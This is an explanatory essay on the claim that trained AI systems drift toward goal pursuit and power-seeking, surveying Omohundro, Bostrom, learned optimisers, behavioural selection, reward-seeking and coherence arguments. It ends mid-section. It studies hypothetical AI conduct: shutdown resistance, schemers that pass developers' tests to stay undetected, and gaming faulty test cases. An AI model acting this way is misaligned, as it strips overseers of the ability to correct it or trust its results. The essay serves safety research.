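# Whether optimising systems drift toward pursuing goals and taking control

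## What the drift claim says

The drift claim holds that systems shaped by an optimisation process, including AI systems, tend to end up pursuing goals, seeking power and controlling outcomes, even if nobody designed them to. An optimisation process is any process that repeatedly keeps what scores better on some measure, such as the training of a neural network, competition between firms or natural selection. Power means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Much of the case for expecting advanced AI to escape human control depends on some version of this claim. Critics reply that a system's design and training data determine what it becomes, and that no general tendency overrides them.

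### Origins

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the thesis its modern form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in a 2008 conference volume. The paper argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and their goals, and acquire resources. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his conference presentation, uses the example of a chess robot that resists shutdown, copies itself onto other machines and steals resources so that it can play more chess. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) gives a shorter version of the argument, in which a system whose goal is to play good chess should try to prevent its own shutdown because it would play no chess afterwards.

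In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) recast the argument as two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, so great intelligence does not guarantee benign aims. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some means, such as survival and resources, serve so many different goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that most people have good reason to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

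Omohundro and Bostrom both start from a system that already has a goal. Omohundro's talk defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by acting in the world, and Bostrom's theses concern agents with final goals. So neither had to explain why a trained network would have goals.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, made that a separate premise when she laid out the argument for AI catastrophe in order to look for holes in it. Her outline has three parts. Any given superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed; the outcomes that such systems want will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe; and the future will then very likely be bad, because the systems could take control of it, either in a rapid takeover or by slowly accumulating resources. For the premise about goal-directedness she listed three reasons:

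- Goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable, so people will want systems that have it.
- Machine learning may produce goal-directed systems without anyone intending to.
- Coherence arguments, which hold that inconsistent choices cost an agent something by its own standards, may imply that a somewhat goal-directed system will become more so over time.

The reasons are independent, and only those from training and from coherence concern drift, meaning goal pursuit that arises or grows without anyone deciding that it should. A company that builds an agent because agents earn money has made that decision.

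### Four steps

The drift claim overlaps with Grace's outline but leaves out whether the goals are bad. It consists of four steps.

1. Goals emerge unplanned: optimisation produces systems that pursue goals, or pursue different goals from the intended ones, although nobody aimed at this.
2. Goal pursuit grows stronger: through more training, competition or self-revision, such systems come to pursue their goals more consistently and in more situations.
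3. Goals lead to seeking power: systems with strong goals try to gain resources and influence and to avoid shutdown, because these help with almost anything.
4. Systems that seek power come to dominate: goal-directed systems, and not people, determine important outcomes.

Any of these claims can be true while those next to it are false. A trained system might acquire a goal but pursue it no more inventively than a thermostat maintains a temperature. A system might pursue a goal persistently but have no use for power because the goal is close at hand. Grace gives the example of someone who cares most about winning the timed chess game they are playing, and who should not spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess. A system might also seek power and fail to get it, or become dominant without seeking power. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review of the philosophical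 arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini point out that people may hand over power voluntarily because the systems are useful, as when a military gives AI control of its drones. They add that developers might deliberately give a system power-seeking goals, in which case the instrumental argument is not needed.

Separating the claim's four steps matters when estimating its probability. If each step has an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the whole claim has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. Evidence for one step does little to support the others, and much of the dispute comes from treating a result about one step as a result about all four.

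### What it means to pursue a goal

Two different programs could get through a maze whose exit is reached by turning left at each of ten junctions. One, the left-turner, has a single rule, which is to go left at every junction. The other, the searcher, has a map and a description of the exit. It tries out sequences of turns on the map, works out where each would end, and carries out the shortest one that ends at the exit. Both programs make ten left turns, so a record of their moves would not show which program was running.

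Then someone walls off the sixth corridor. The left-turner walks up to the new wall and stays there. Once the wall is on its map, the searcher computes a detour. Only the searcher is goal-directed, because it chooses actions for their expected results and so changes course when circumstances change. If training, rather than a programmer, had produced its search procedure, researchers would call the searcher a learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser.

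Success in many different mazes is still weak evidence that a program is searching. A program that follows the left wall will get out of any maze whose walls all connect to the outer one, even though it contains no description of an exit. Grace imagines a larger machine of this type, built from a huge number of "if X then Y" reflexes, that reliably tidies a house. It would tidy familiar rooms without looking for strange new ways to tidy them, and she sees no pressure on it to become more consistent.

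The utility maximiser is at the opposite extreme from the reflex machine. It always takes the action that does best on one fixed scale of value, given its beliefs. No physical system can fully do this, because the computation is intractable. Grace describes something like a spectrum between the two, with a thermostat at one end, then a thermostat that also works the windows, and much further along a system that upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees.

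She objects that "goal-directed" can mean different points on this spectrum in different premises of the standard argument. The reasoning that a system with goals will seek power works best near the maximising end, but economic demand may favour only systems in the middle, and she was unsure what kind of system training most naturally produces. Any forces that push systems along the spectrum also have finite strength, so how fast they work and how far a system must move before it is dangerous are empirical questions.

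A search is also limited by the options it covers. The searcher in the maze chooses only among turns. If its map included the doors and the caretaker who locks them, the shortest plan might involve keeping the caretaker away. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, argues against Omohundro that a chess program's goal has meaning only within its search space, which contains positions and moves but no power switch. This is true of ordinary chess programs, which have a goal without any tendency to seek power. The objection is weaker against a system that can reason about its operators and its own hardware, which is the kind Omohundro had in mind.

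### Training and the selection rule

A modern AI model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers. Its behaviour comes from training rather than line-by-line programming. Training changes the numbers a little at a time so that the network's outputs score better. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes three stages of training for language models. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of web text. Mid-training and fine-tuning continue with better text and worked examples of reasoning. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader (which can be a program, another model or a person) scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely.

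Reinforcement learning used to be a small part of training. For DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, it took about 5 percent as many processor-hours as pre-training, by Lambert's figures; for Reflection AI's Beam, from October 2026, it took more than 1.7 times as many. Lambert puts the number of training environments at about a million and calls this training "agentic", meaning that the model works through tasks of many steps, often with software tools. Developers thus already deliberately train systems to pursue goals. If anything remains unplanned, it is mostly which goals a system acquires and how far it will go to achieve them.

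A rule from evolutionary theory describes what repeated scoring does to a mixture of strategies:

new share = old share × fitness ÷ average fitness

A strategy's fitness is the score it earns, and the average weights each strategy by its share. In a population, a strategy's share is the fraction of members that use it. In a single model, it is the probability that the model uses the strategy on a given attempt.

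Suppose that every round brings new mazes, and that searchers escape 90 percent of them and left-turners 60 percent. Searchers start at 1 percent of the population. Average fitness is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.603, so after one round the searchers' share is 0.01 × 0.9 ÷ 0.603, or about 1.5 percent. The ratio of searchers to left-turners grows by a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 each round. It starts at 1 to 99 and, because 1.5¹² is about 130, reaches about 130 to 99 after twelve rounds. Searchers make up 47 percent of the population after eleven rounds, 57 percent after twelve, and 97 percent after twenty. This can happen even if whoever set the mazes cared only about exits and never thought about search.

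The same arithmetic shows that the drift claim depends on more than selection. The searcher's advantage comes from variety in the tasks. In the unchanging maze with ten left turns, both programs score 1, so their ratio stays the same however long training continues. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model of when training selects for reasoning about reward over behaviour that scores well without it. Its related hypothesis is that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. The size of the advantage also affects how quickly searchers spread. With scores of 0.61 against 0.60, they would need about 280 rounds to exceed a half share. Something other than selection must also produce the first searcher, because a strategy with a share of zero keeps a share of zero.

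A high average score does not always ensure that a strategy survives selection. A strategy that scores 0.9 in nine rounds and 0 in the tenth averages 0.81, which is better than a steady 0.6, but the zero eliminates it. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) uses this feature of selection in a model of "lineages", meaning the deployed copies of a model family or the successive versions of an agent. All copies face the same conditions at once, so a lineage whose copies all take an unrewarded action leaves no successors, however many copies there were.

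Researchers are still studying how closely real training follows the rule. *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (2026) derives a close relative of it for populations of learning agents, in which policies that earn more than the current average become more common and the rest become rarer. In that theory, though, the rewards emerge from the agents' own dynamics instead of being fixed beforehand. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) obtains "replicator-like dynamics", a version of the rule with random fluctuations, for language models in reinforcement learning. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a given trait more common, and tests it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines. So the selection rule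 is a fair first approximation of what training does to strategies that are already present, but it leaves open whether the strategies that score best are the goal-directed ones.

### Three readings of "by default"

Defenders of the drift claim often say that its steps happen "by default", meaning unless someone makes a targeted effort to prevent them. The phrase can express three claims of very different strength.

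If the drift claim is read as a logical necessity, it means that every sufficiently capable system must behave this way. Omohundro comes close to this with the phrase "of any design", but in his talk he said "almost every" powerful system and described odd cases in which a system would want to change its own goals. The necessity reading is false, because a single counterexample refutes it and Bales and colleagues give one: resources are of little help to an agent whose goal is to do nothing. The serious arguments do not depend on this reading.

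A weaker reading concerns how likely power is to help achieve a goal picked at random from all possible goals. Bostrom's phrase "a wide range of final goals" expresses this informally. Calculating the likelihood requires choosing a probability distribution over goals, and the answer may change with the choice. In his later book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called existential catastrophe "the default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the reasoning behind that statement by supposing that an agent's desires are picked at random. According to Bales and colleagues, he concluded that some of the proposed means are plausibly useful across goals in general, and others are not.

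The remaining reading is a forecast about systems built with the kinds of networks, texts and graders that companies use now. Nobody picks the goals of such systems at random. Bales and colleagues credit the AI researcher Ben Goertzel with the observation that human intentions, technical limits and training materials will constrain them. Instrumental convergence could therefore hold for most possible goals but be irrelevant to the ones that training produces. This also weakens the sceptics' case, since Gallow's negative results assume random desires too. Bostrom noted that the orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, not which are easy to build, so it provides no forecast either.

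Bostrom listed three ways to predict what a superintelligent system would do: from the competence of its designers, from motives it inherits from a human template, or from convergent instrumental reasons. The third can be used even when nobody knows the system's goals in detail, which makes it attractive for reasoning about future AI but also hard to check. A forecast based on a theorem about random goals needs the further premise that trained goals are typical in the relevant respect, and only observation of trained systems can support that premise.

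Forecasts, unlike theorems, also go out of date because the systems they describe change. A forecast about models like R1 concerned systems that had learned almost entirely by predicting text, but the same forecast applied to a model like Beam concerns a system whose training used more processor time on graded attempts than on text.

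## The argument that training selects for goals

The argument for expecting unplanned goals starts with the number and variety of situations a network must handle. If there are only a few, training can give the network a good response to each. If they are too many or too varied for that, the network scores better when training gives it a procedure for working out a response on the spot. That procedure needs a standard for telling good responses from bad ones, and a standard that guides the choice of actions is most of what it takes to have a goal.

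### Conditions for learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, sets out conditions under which training is likely to produce a learned optimiser. It defines an optimiser by its internal structure, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in, but it is not an optimiser because it does not search.

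Their main condition is variety of tasks, and they support it with a budget calculation. "Optimisation power" here means, loosely, how far a process narrows down the possible behaviours to good ones. Training has a total of P to spend on N kinds of task. It can spend f(x) on a general search procedure of power x, which the network can use on every kind of task, and split the remainder evenly among responses tailored to each kind. Each kind of task then receives

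(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

For example, suppose P is 10,000 and a search procedure of power x uses x² of it. With one kind of task, the best x is 0.5, so nearly all of P goes into the tailored response. With 100 kinds, the best x is 50. Search then uses a quarter of P, and each kind of task gets 75 from tailoring and 50 from search, for a total of 125, compared with 100 from tailoring alone.

Training is also more likely to produce a search procedure when the network is large enough to contain one. A bias towards compact solutions helps too, because a short procedure can replace a long list of responses. Penalties on computing time make search less likely, since looking up a response is faster than searching for one.

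Nobody knows the function f for real networks, so the calculation gives a direction but no threshold. It also doesn't determine which objective the program will pursue. Suppose every exit in the training mazes were painted green. A program that searches for exits and one that searches for green things would earn identical scores, so training would not favour either. In a maze with a green fire extinguisher, the second program would plan an efficient route to the extinguisher. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

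### What hard research requires

Hubinger and his co-authors reasoned from the training process, whereas Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, reasoned backwards from what a powerful system would be able to do. Barnett and Gillen both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with AI risk, but stated that the views were their own. They considered AI that could do research on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer.

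Such work is "hard" in the specific sense that very few of the possible sequences of actions succeed, the obstacles are new and varied, and people can specify the task only by its outcome. Someone can follow a recipe for a cake without knowing what a cake is for. Nobody has a recipe for curing cancer, but a cure is fairly easy to describe. It would remove the cancer cells and leave the patient otherwise unharmed.

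From this they argue that a system able to do hard research must be approximately consequentialist, meaning that its behaviour is well described as taking actions to achieve an outcome. For example, someone designing a fusion rocket has to test the steel and then, depending on the results, renegotiate with the supplier or find another. No stored list of responses could cover every obstacle of this kind, and computing all the responses in advance would take far more work than finding them as the obstacles appear. A system that reliably overcomes them must therefore be able to recognise which responses still lead to the outcome. If it has overcome a hundred obstacles on the way to a goal, it can probably overcome another roughly similar one.

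They also offer a formal definition. Write a for the system's early actions, s for the later state of the world and g for whether the goal was achieved. A goal is consequentialist if

MI(a; g | s) ≤ ε

where MI is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, and ε is a small number. In words, anyone who already knows how things turned out learns almost nothing more about success from knowing what the system did. A cure for cancer meets this definition, since examining the patients is enough. "Never tell a lie" does not, because whether the system obeyed depends on the actions themselves.

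Barnett and Gillen accept that such a system could be far from optimal, and that it could pursue outcomes within constraints rather than by any means necessary. But they expect simple constraints to fail against a system that searches creatively. A ban on false statements, for example, would still let the system mislead people by choosing which truths to mention.

The argument makes it hard to imagine a system like the left-turner in the maze curing cancer. It is less successful as an argument about drift, because anyone who trains a system to cure cancer has asked it to pursue an outcome. Barnett and Gillen expect the system to pursue a different outcome from the intended one, because training on behaviour doesn't determine many features of a goal. A system could also be able to pursue outcomes without having a goal of its own, if it worked tenaciously towards whatever its instructions specified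 and pursued nothing once the job was done. The argument covers only hard tasks, and Barnett and Gillen grant that AI could be both useful and safe when doing easier ones, such as writing relatively simple code.

### Selection on behaviour

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) combines ideas that had circulated for years into an account of which rival motives training will favour. It analyses "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside the AI that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence to the extent that it causes behaviour that leads training to strengthen it. Its influence also depends on how likely it was to begin with, much as an updated belief depends on its prior probability.

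In this model, a motivation is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to some result X. The definition is deliberately broad, so X could be a high score, a world full of paperclips, or a closing bracket after every opening bracket. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that any behaviour fits the definition if X can be the action itself. Showing that training selects for motivations in this sense is therefore not enough to show that it selects for goal-directed systems.

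The model is a causal graph. In a simplified version for a coding agent, the agent's actions affect how many test cases its program passes and how well another model rates it. These two numbers add up to the reward, which determines which patterns have influence when the company deploys the agent. That influence has further effects on the world. To estimate how well a motive will do in training, one finds it on the graph and works out whether an agent pursuing it would also increase its own influence.

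Very different motives pass this test. Suppose that one of the test cases contains an error, so that a correct program fails it. The agent can pass anyway by writing in the expected wrong answer, and it might do so for any of these reasons:

- A reward-seeker writes in the wrong answer because the grader will reward it.
- A schemer, which pursues some long-term outcome and needs influence to bring it about, does so because a low score might lead training to change it.
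- A bundle of habits (a "kludge", in the essay's term) does so because one of its habits is to make failing tests pass.

All of the agents get full marks, so developers cannot use the training record to distinguish them. The agent the developers wanted would write a correct program and lose the mark.

Even a small pressure against the intended motive can matter. If 2 percent of test cases contain errors, the intended agent scores 0.98 and its rivals score 1. Under the selection rule, a rival that starts with a 1 percent share would overtake it after about 230 rounds. Correcting the test cases would remove this pressure. The developers could also tell the agent during training that passing the faulty tests is acceptable, which would remove the conflict between obeying instructions and scoring well.

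These motives would lead to different behaviour outside training. Developers could run what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, in which they credibly offer high reward for something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept, even knowing that the developers would then try to train the tendency away. A schemer, which cares about its own future influence, would decline so that it stays undetected. Mallen and Shlegeris consider schemers the most dangerous, because long-term power helps with almost any long-term goal. They expect reward-seekers to be somewhat easier to control, since they would probably keep following local incentives. Bundles of habits are the least predictable. Some would behave in deployment much as they did in training, and others might include a goal that leads them to seize power when an opportunity arises.

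Testing by developers also affects which kinds of model are likely to remain. A company that tests its models before release can discard reward-seekers that fail, but it may keep a schemer that understands the test and behaves well throughout. Whether testing makes things better or worse therefore depends on how often it catches schemers.

### What the starting point contributes

Several motives can earn the maximum score, so selection alone does not determine which one a model learns. Pre-training on human text makes some patterns common before reinforcement learning begins and leaves others so rare that the model never tries them. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that many current models finish training without learning certain ways of cheating because they never happened to try them.

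Research on reasoning models supports this emphasis. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning often works by choosing among strategies already present in the pre-training data, and that improving those strategies can be a secondary source of the gains. It also finds that training can route different problems to different strategies, so one strategy need not take over on every problem. This is roughly how a bundle of habits would develop. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* also emphasises "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which early differences between strategies grow during training.

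Other influences conflict with one another. A single general motive such as "get a high score" may take fewer of the network's parameters to store than hundreds of separate habits, but the habits are quicker to run. A schemer has to reason from its long-term goal to the usefulness of a good score, a step that a reward-seeker can skip. A schemer that only chases reward throughout training might also gradually lose the goal that reward was meant to serve. Nobody has a reliable way to combine these considerations, and the essay does not try to.

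### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* makes one part of this dispute precise enough to calculate. Its toy model divides a system's attempts at a task into those that include reasoning about how to get reward and those that rely on "local" skill, meaning know-how specific to the task. Training changes how often the system reasons about reward, and it also improves whichever way of working the system practises. Either way of working can eventually reach a perfect score, so neither has a built-in advantage at the end. The outcome depends on three quantities:

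- The skill gap is how much better attempts with reward reasoning score at the start than attempts without it.
- Learnability is how fast a way of working improves with practice.
- Transfer is how much training in one environment (a set of tasks with its own grader) changes the system's behaviour in another.

In a single environment, reward reasoning can win if it starts ahead of local skill and local skill does not catch up too quickly. It can also win from an even start if it improves fast enough to pull ahead.

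Suppose, as an illustration, that attempts with reward reasoning always score 0.9, while local skill starts at 0.5 and improves by 0.1 a round until it also reaches 0.9. Suppose too that the system begins by reasoning about reward in 1 attempt out of 100. Over the first four rounds, the selection rule multiplies the odds of reward reasoning by 0.9 ÷ 0.5, 0.9 ÷ 0.6, 0.9 ÷ 0.7 and 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 3.9 in total. After that the scores are equal, so reward reasoning stays at about 4 percent of attempts however long training continues, because local skill caught up before reward reasoning became common.

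Adding environments changes the result, even if each environment stays the same, because a tendency to think about the grader can carry over from one to another, whereas knowing the quirks of one may be useless in the next. Suppose that training in each environment shifts the log-odds of reward reasoning in every other environment by a tenth as much as in its own, and that local skill does not transfer at all. With ten environments, the exponent on 3.9 becomes 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and reward reasoning reaches about 12 percent of attempts. With 40 environments, the exponent is 4.9, and reward reasoning reaches 89 percent.

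*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* provides some independent support for including transfer. In its derivation, the change in an attempt's probability is proportional to its current probability times a weighted sum of how well other attempts did, including attempts at other prompts. The weights express how strongly an update on one attempt affects another. The derivation does not show that reasoning about reward transfers better than ordinary skill, which is the assumption the example mainly depends on.

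*Physics of RL* then simulates environments that differ in their starting skills, learning speeds and similarity to one another. Reward-seeking still became more likely as the number of environments grew, provided it gave a skill advantage on average and transferred at least as well as direct skill. When the starting probability of reward reasoning was lower, training needed more environments before reward reasoning took over. This relationship followed a scaling law that was nearly a straight line on log-log axes, so each tenfold cut in the starting probability could be offset by multiplying the number of environments by a roughly constant factor. If real training behaved this way, making a bad motive rare at the start would delay its takeover without ruling it out.

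Real training might not behave this way. The model treats reward-seeking as a single quantity, and assumes that each attempt either contains it or does not and that the two ways of working share no skills. The last assumption is implausible, since a system that is good at programming is presumably also good at programming to please a grader. Allowing for this overlap would make reward-seeking more likely to dominate. Adding a penalty for the extra reasoning, as one commenter proposed, could make it less likely to.

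The post proposes experiments that could settle some of this. Researchers would train small models to have a known skill gap and a known starting rate of reward reasoning, run reinforcement learning in one environment and then in several, and check whether a lower starting rate is enough to produce reward-seekers when there are more environments. If the number of environments made no difference, the case for expecting varied training to produce reward-seekers would lose its main mechanism.

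### Measuring the pressures

The selection rule already indicates what such experiments should measure. For a trait that some attempts have and others lack, it can be rearranged as

change in share = share × (1 − share) × (score with trait − score without trait) ÷ average score

The formula contains no term for why the scores differ. If attempts that mention the grader also tend to be longer, and longer attempts score better, then mentioning the grader will spread even if it contributes nothing to the score. The spread of a trait therefore does not show that it was useful.

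Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research and other organisations developed Trait Selection Decomposition to quantify training pressures, and tested the framework on several reinforcement-learning pipelines. They wanted measurements because the debate had consisted mostly of qualitative arguments, which are hard to compare and test.

A fair test of whether variety favours reward-seeking would also hold computation fixed, since adding environments would otherwise add training. Variety would still matter in the earlier example, where four rounds in each of 40 environments make 160 rounds. If a developer used all 160 on one environment, local skill would catch up with reward reasoning after four, and the other 156 would do nothing to spread reward reasoning. If the developer divided the rounds among 40 environments, the model would keep encountering tasks at which its local skill was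 still poor. With very little computation, the advantage of variety could disappear, because weak transfer would not have time to add up.

### When habits win

By the same reasoning, training should produce habits and no general motive under some conditions, most clearly when it lacks variety. Mallen and Shlegeris consider it highly plausible that developers use only a handful of kinds of grader, in which case a separate motive for each kind would be enough for a maximum score. Training also favours habits when they start out competent, when they improve quickly, or when the grader penalises long reasoning.

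Other things transfer between environments besides reward-seeking. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic is useful in many environments and has nothing to do with reward. The same could be said of careful reading, checking one's work and trying to do what the user asked. If varied training favours whatever works everywhere, it favours these too, and they start out much more probable than reward-seeking. Reward-seeking has an advantage over them only where graders reward something other than good work, so the quality of the graders matters at least as much as the number of environments.

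But habits may not be enough as training expands. Whenever a system has no habit for an environment but can work out what the grader will reward, training strengthens the general motive at the expense of the specific ones. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this with the way language models learn general patterns of text as well as memorising passages. The comparison is suggestive, but larger models also memorise more passages word for word.

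### Is reward what a trained system pursues?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner disputed the idea that reinforcement learning naturally produces reward-seekers. He argued that reward is a signal the training algorithm uses to adjust the network, strengthening whatever computations led up to it. Those computations need not represent reward. A robot that earns reward for picking up litter might acquire a pattern such as "if there is litter in the centre of view, reach for it". In Turner's account, training builds up a collection of such context-dependent patterns. If the robot never pressed its own reward button during training, then training did not strengthen any tendency to press it.

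This is correct as a description of the algorithm, and the behavioural selection model incorporates it. Researchers still dispute whether thoughts about reward are among the computations that precede high scores. A simple game-playing network with no concept of a grader could not have had such thoughts. Language models have read a great deal about graders and training, so the starting probability of such thoughts is above zero, which is enough for the selection argument to apply. For an early test of this, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised a way to track whether a model prefers to please its grader or some other authority as reinforcement learning proceeds. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate their effect in the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it.

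The order of events matters more in Turner's account than in the selection model. If a system tries a crude form of cheating early in training, gets caught, and learns to avoid anything similar, it may never discover a subtle form that would have scored better. Mallen and Shlegeris consider this kind of path-dependence somewhat plausible and concede that their model would be of little help if training usually worked this way.

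Even if Turner is right, unplanned goals could still emerge. A commenter on *Physics of RL* imagined a health assistant whose reward depends on the user's heart rate, sleep and number of steps. The assistant might end up planning to maximise those figures without needing to think about reward. In an extreme version, it forces the user to exercise and prevents anyone from switching it off. Turner's objection therefore applies only to the goal of pursuing reward, and does not weaken the broader argument about learned optimisers.

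### Counting goals

Some arguments for expecting schemers rely on how many possible schemers there are. Almost any long-term goal gives a system a reason to score well in training, but only a narrow set of goals matches what the developers intended. If training picks among the goals that fit the data, it would seem more likely to produce a schemer. Barnett and Gillen reason this way when they list the features of a goal that training leaves undetermined.

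The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a cautious form of the argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023). His "hazy" version holds that there are many ways to be a schemer and that nobody understands training well enough to rule them out, so the possibility deserves substantial weight. It does not claim that each goal is equally likely. He put the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for goal-directed systems that are sophisticated enough to scheme and are trained with baseline methods.

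Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn anything. A network trained on ten of 20 yes-or-no questions could answer the other ten in 1,024 ways. All of these are equally consistent with the training data, but only one is entirely correct. Someone who counted possibilities would expect the network to do no better than guessing. Real networks often do far better, because training strongly favours some kinds of solution over others that fit the data equally well.

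The reply defeats any version that treats all goals as equally probable. It is less effective against Carlsmith's, which rests on our not knowing what training favours. But that ignorance is weak support for a number as specific as 25 percent, and counting goals is little help until someone can say how training weights them. A commenter on the behavioural selection essay likewise said that a counting argument must be grounded in what neural networks tend to learn. If networks favour simple goals, for instance, it matters whether "do what the developers intended" is simpler than a typical schemer's goal. Pre-training might make it simpler, since the concept of following someone's intentions appears so often in human writing.

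### Reflection

All of these models describe how training shapes a system's motives from outside, leaving out the possibility that the system examines and revises its own motives. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, praised the behavioural selection essay but said this was its main omission, because he expects such reflection to be among the primary forces shaping the motives of powerful AI.

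Reflection could change the motivations that training selected. A system might notice that its habits conflict and replace them with a few general principles. A system that cared about reward might come to see the reward as interference. One reader of the essay compared this to a person who learns that someone can give them intense pleasure or pain at will, and who would sensibly avoid that someone rather than try to earn the pleasure. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that long chains of reasoning, or notes that copies of a system leave for one another, could produce preferences very different from anything training rewarded, though they describe current thinking about this as speculative.

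How much this matters depends on when a system reconsiders its motives. During training, graders see some of the results, and selection continues to act on them. After deployment, the changes may show up only in behaviour that nobody is scoring.

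## The argument that agents make themselves more consistent

The coherence argument is an attempt to predict which way a system's motives will change once the system, or anyone else, starts revising them. Inconsistent choices leave an agent worse off by its own standards, so it has a reason to remove the conflicts between motives that cause them. Any process that selects agents for success also favours agents with fewer of these conflicts. An agent with no conflicts left would act like a utility maximiser. Defenders of the drift claim use this argument to support its second step, that goal pursuit grows stronger.

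### Money pumps

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay one euro to swap any of these for the one it prefers. It owns A and has 100 euros. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and one euro, and it accepts because it prefers C to A. It then accepts B for C and a euro, and A for B and a euro. The agent now owns A again and has 97 euros. After 33 such rounds it has one euro left.

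Philosophers call this a money pump. The agent has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy (here, refusing every trade) would have left it better off in one respect and worse off in none. Such an agent can lose out even without a trader. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro described someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes time and energy driving in circles.

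This simple pump works only on an agent that does not look ahead. If the agent knew the whole sequence, it would see that the second trade leads back to A with three euros gone. It prefers C to A, so it would stop after the first trade, with C and 99 euros. Philosophers have therefore designed more elaborate pumps for agents that know every offer in advance.

Choices can also be wasteful without going in a circle. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If he buys a liver transplant that saves one life for $1 million and turns down a dialysis machine that saves three for $100,000, he could switch and save two more lives with $900,000 to spare. Once no such improvement remains, his choices will fit some fixed price per life, such as $500,000,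 even if he has never thought of a number. (This ignores complications from options too large for the remaining budget.) The argument leads to a consistent price but does not determine what he should value.

Omohundro used the money pump to predict that self-improving AI would make itself more rational. He argued that markets and natural selection also remove irrational behaviour, but only the kinds that competitors are currently exploiting. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself could look for every possible vulnerability, including those nobody has tried to exploit. It would have an incentive to remove them all, provided this did not use too many resources, and in the limit it would behave like the rational agent of economics textbooks.

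Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve, but adds that people may be unable to spot the remaining inconsistencies in a system much more intelligent than they are. It would then make sense for them to treat the system as coherent.

### What the expected-utility theorem assumes

The textbook agent maximises expected utility. A utility is a number attached to an outcome, and the expected utility of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent's preferences between gambles have this form if and only if they meet four conditions:

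- Completeness: for any gambles X and Y, the agent prefers X, prefers Y or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, then it also prefers a chance p of X to the same chance of Y, when the rest of the gamble is some third thing Z in both cases.
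- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse.

When all four hold, there is a utility function u such that the agent prefers X to Y exactly when the expected value of u is higher for X. Only the zero point and the unit of u are arbitrary, as with temperature scales.

Independence is the condition people most famously violate. In Yudkowsky's version of the Allais paradox, most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90 percent chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. Let nothing have utility 0, $1 million have utility 1 and $5 million have utility v. The first preference requires 1 > 0.9v. The second requires 0.45v > 0.5, which is the same as 0.9v > 1, so no value of v fits both.

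Yudkowsky turns this into a money pump. The second pair of gambles is the first pair preceded by a coin flip that cancels the game half the time. Before the flip, the person pays a penny to switch from the $1 million gamble to the $5 million one. If the game goes ahead, they face the first choice and pay another penny to switch back, which leaves them with their original gamble and two pennies poorer.

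### Any behaviour maximises something

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that maximising expected utility is compatible with any behaviour at all. For any agent, one can define

U(history, action) = 1 if the agent would take that action after that history, and 0 otherwise

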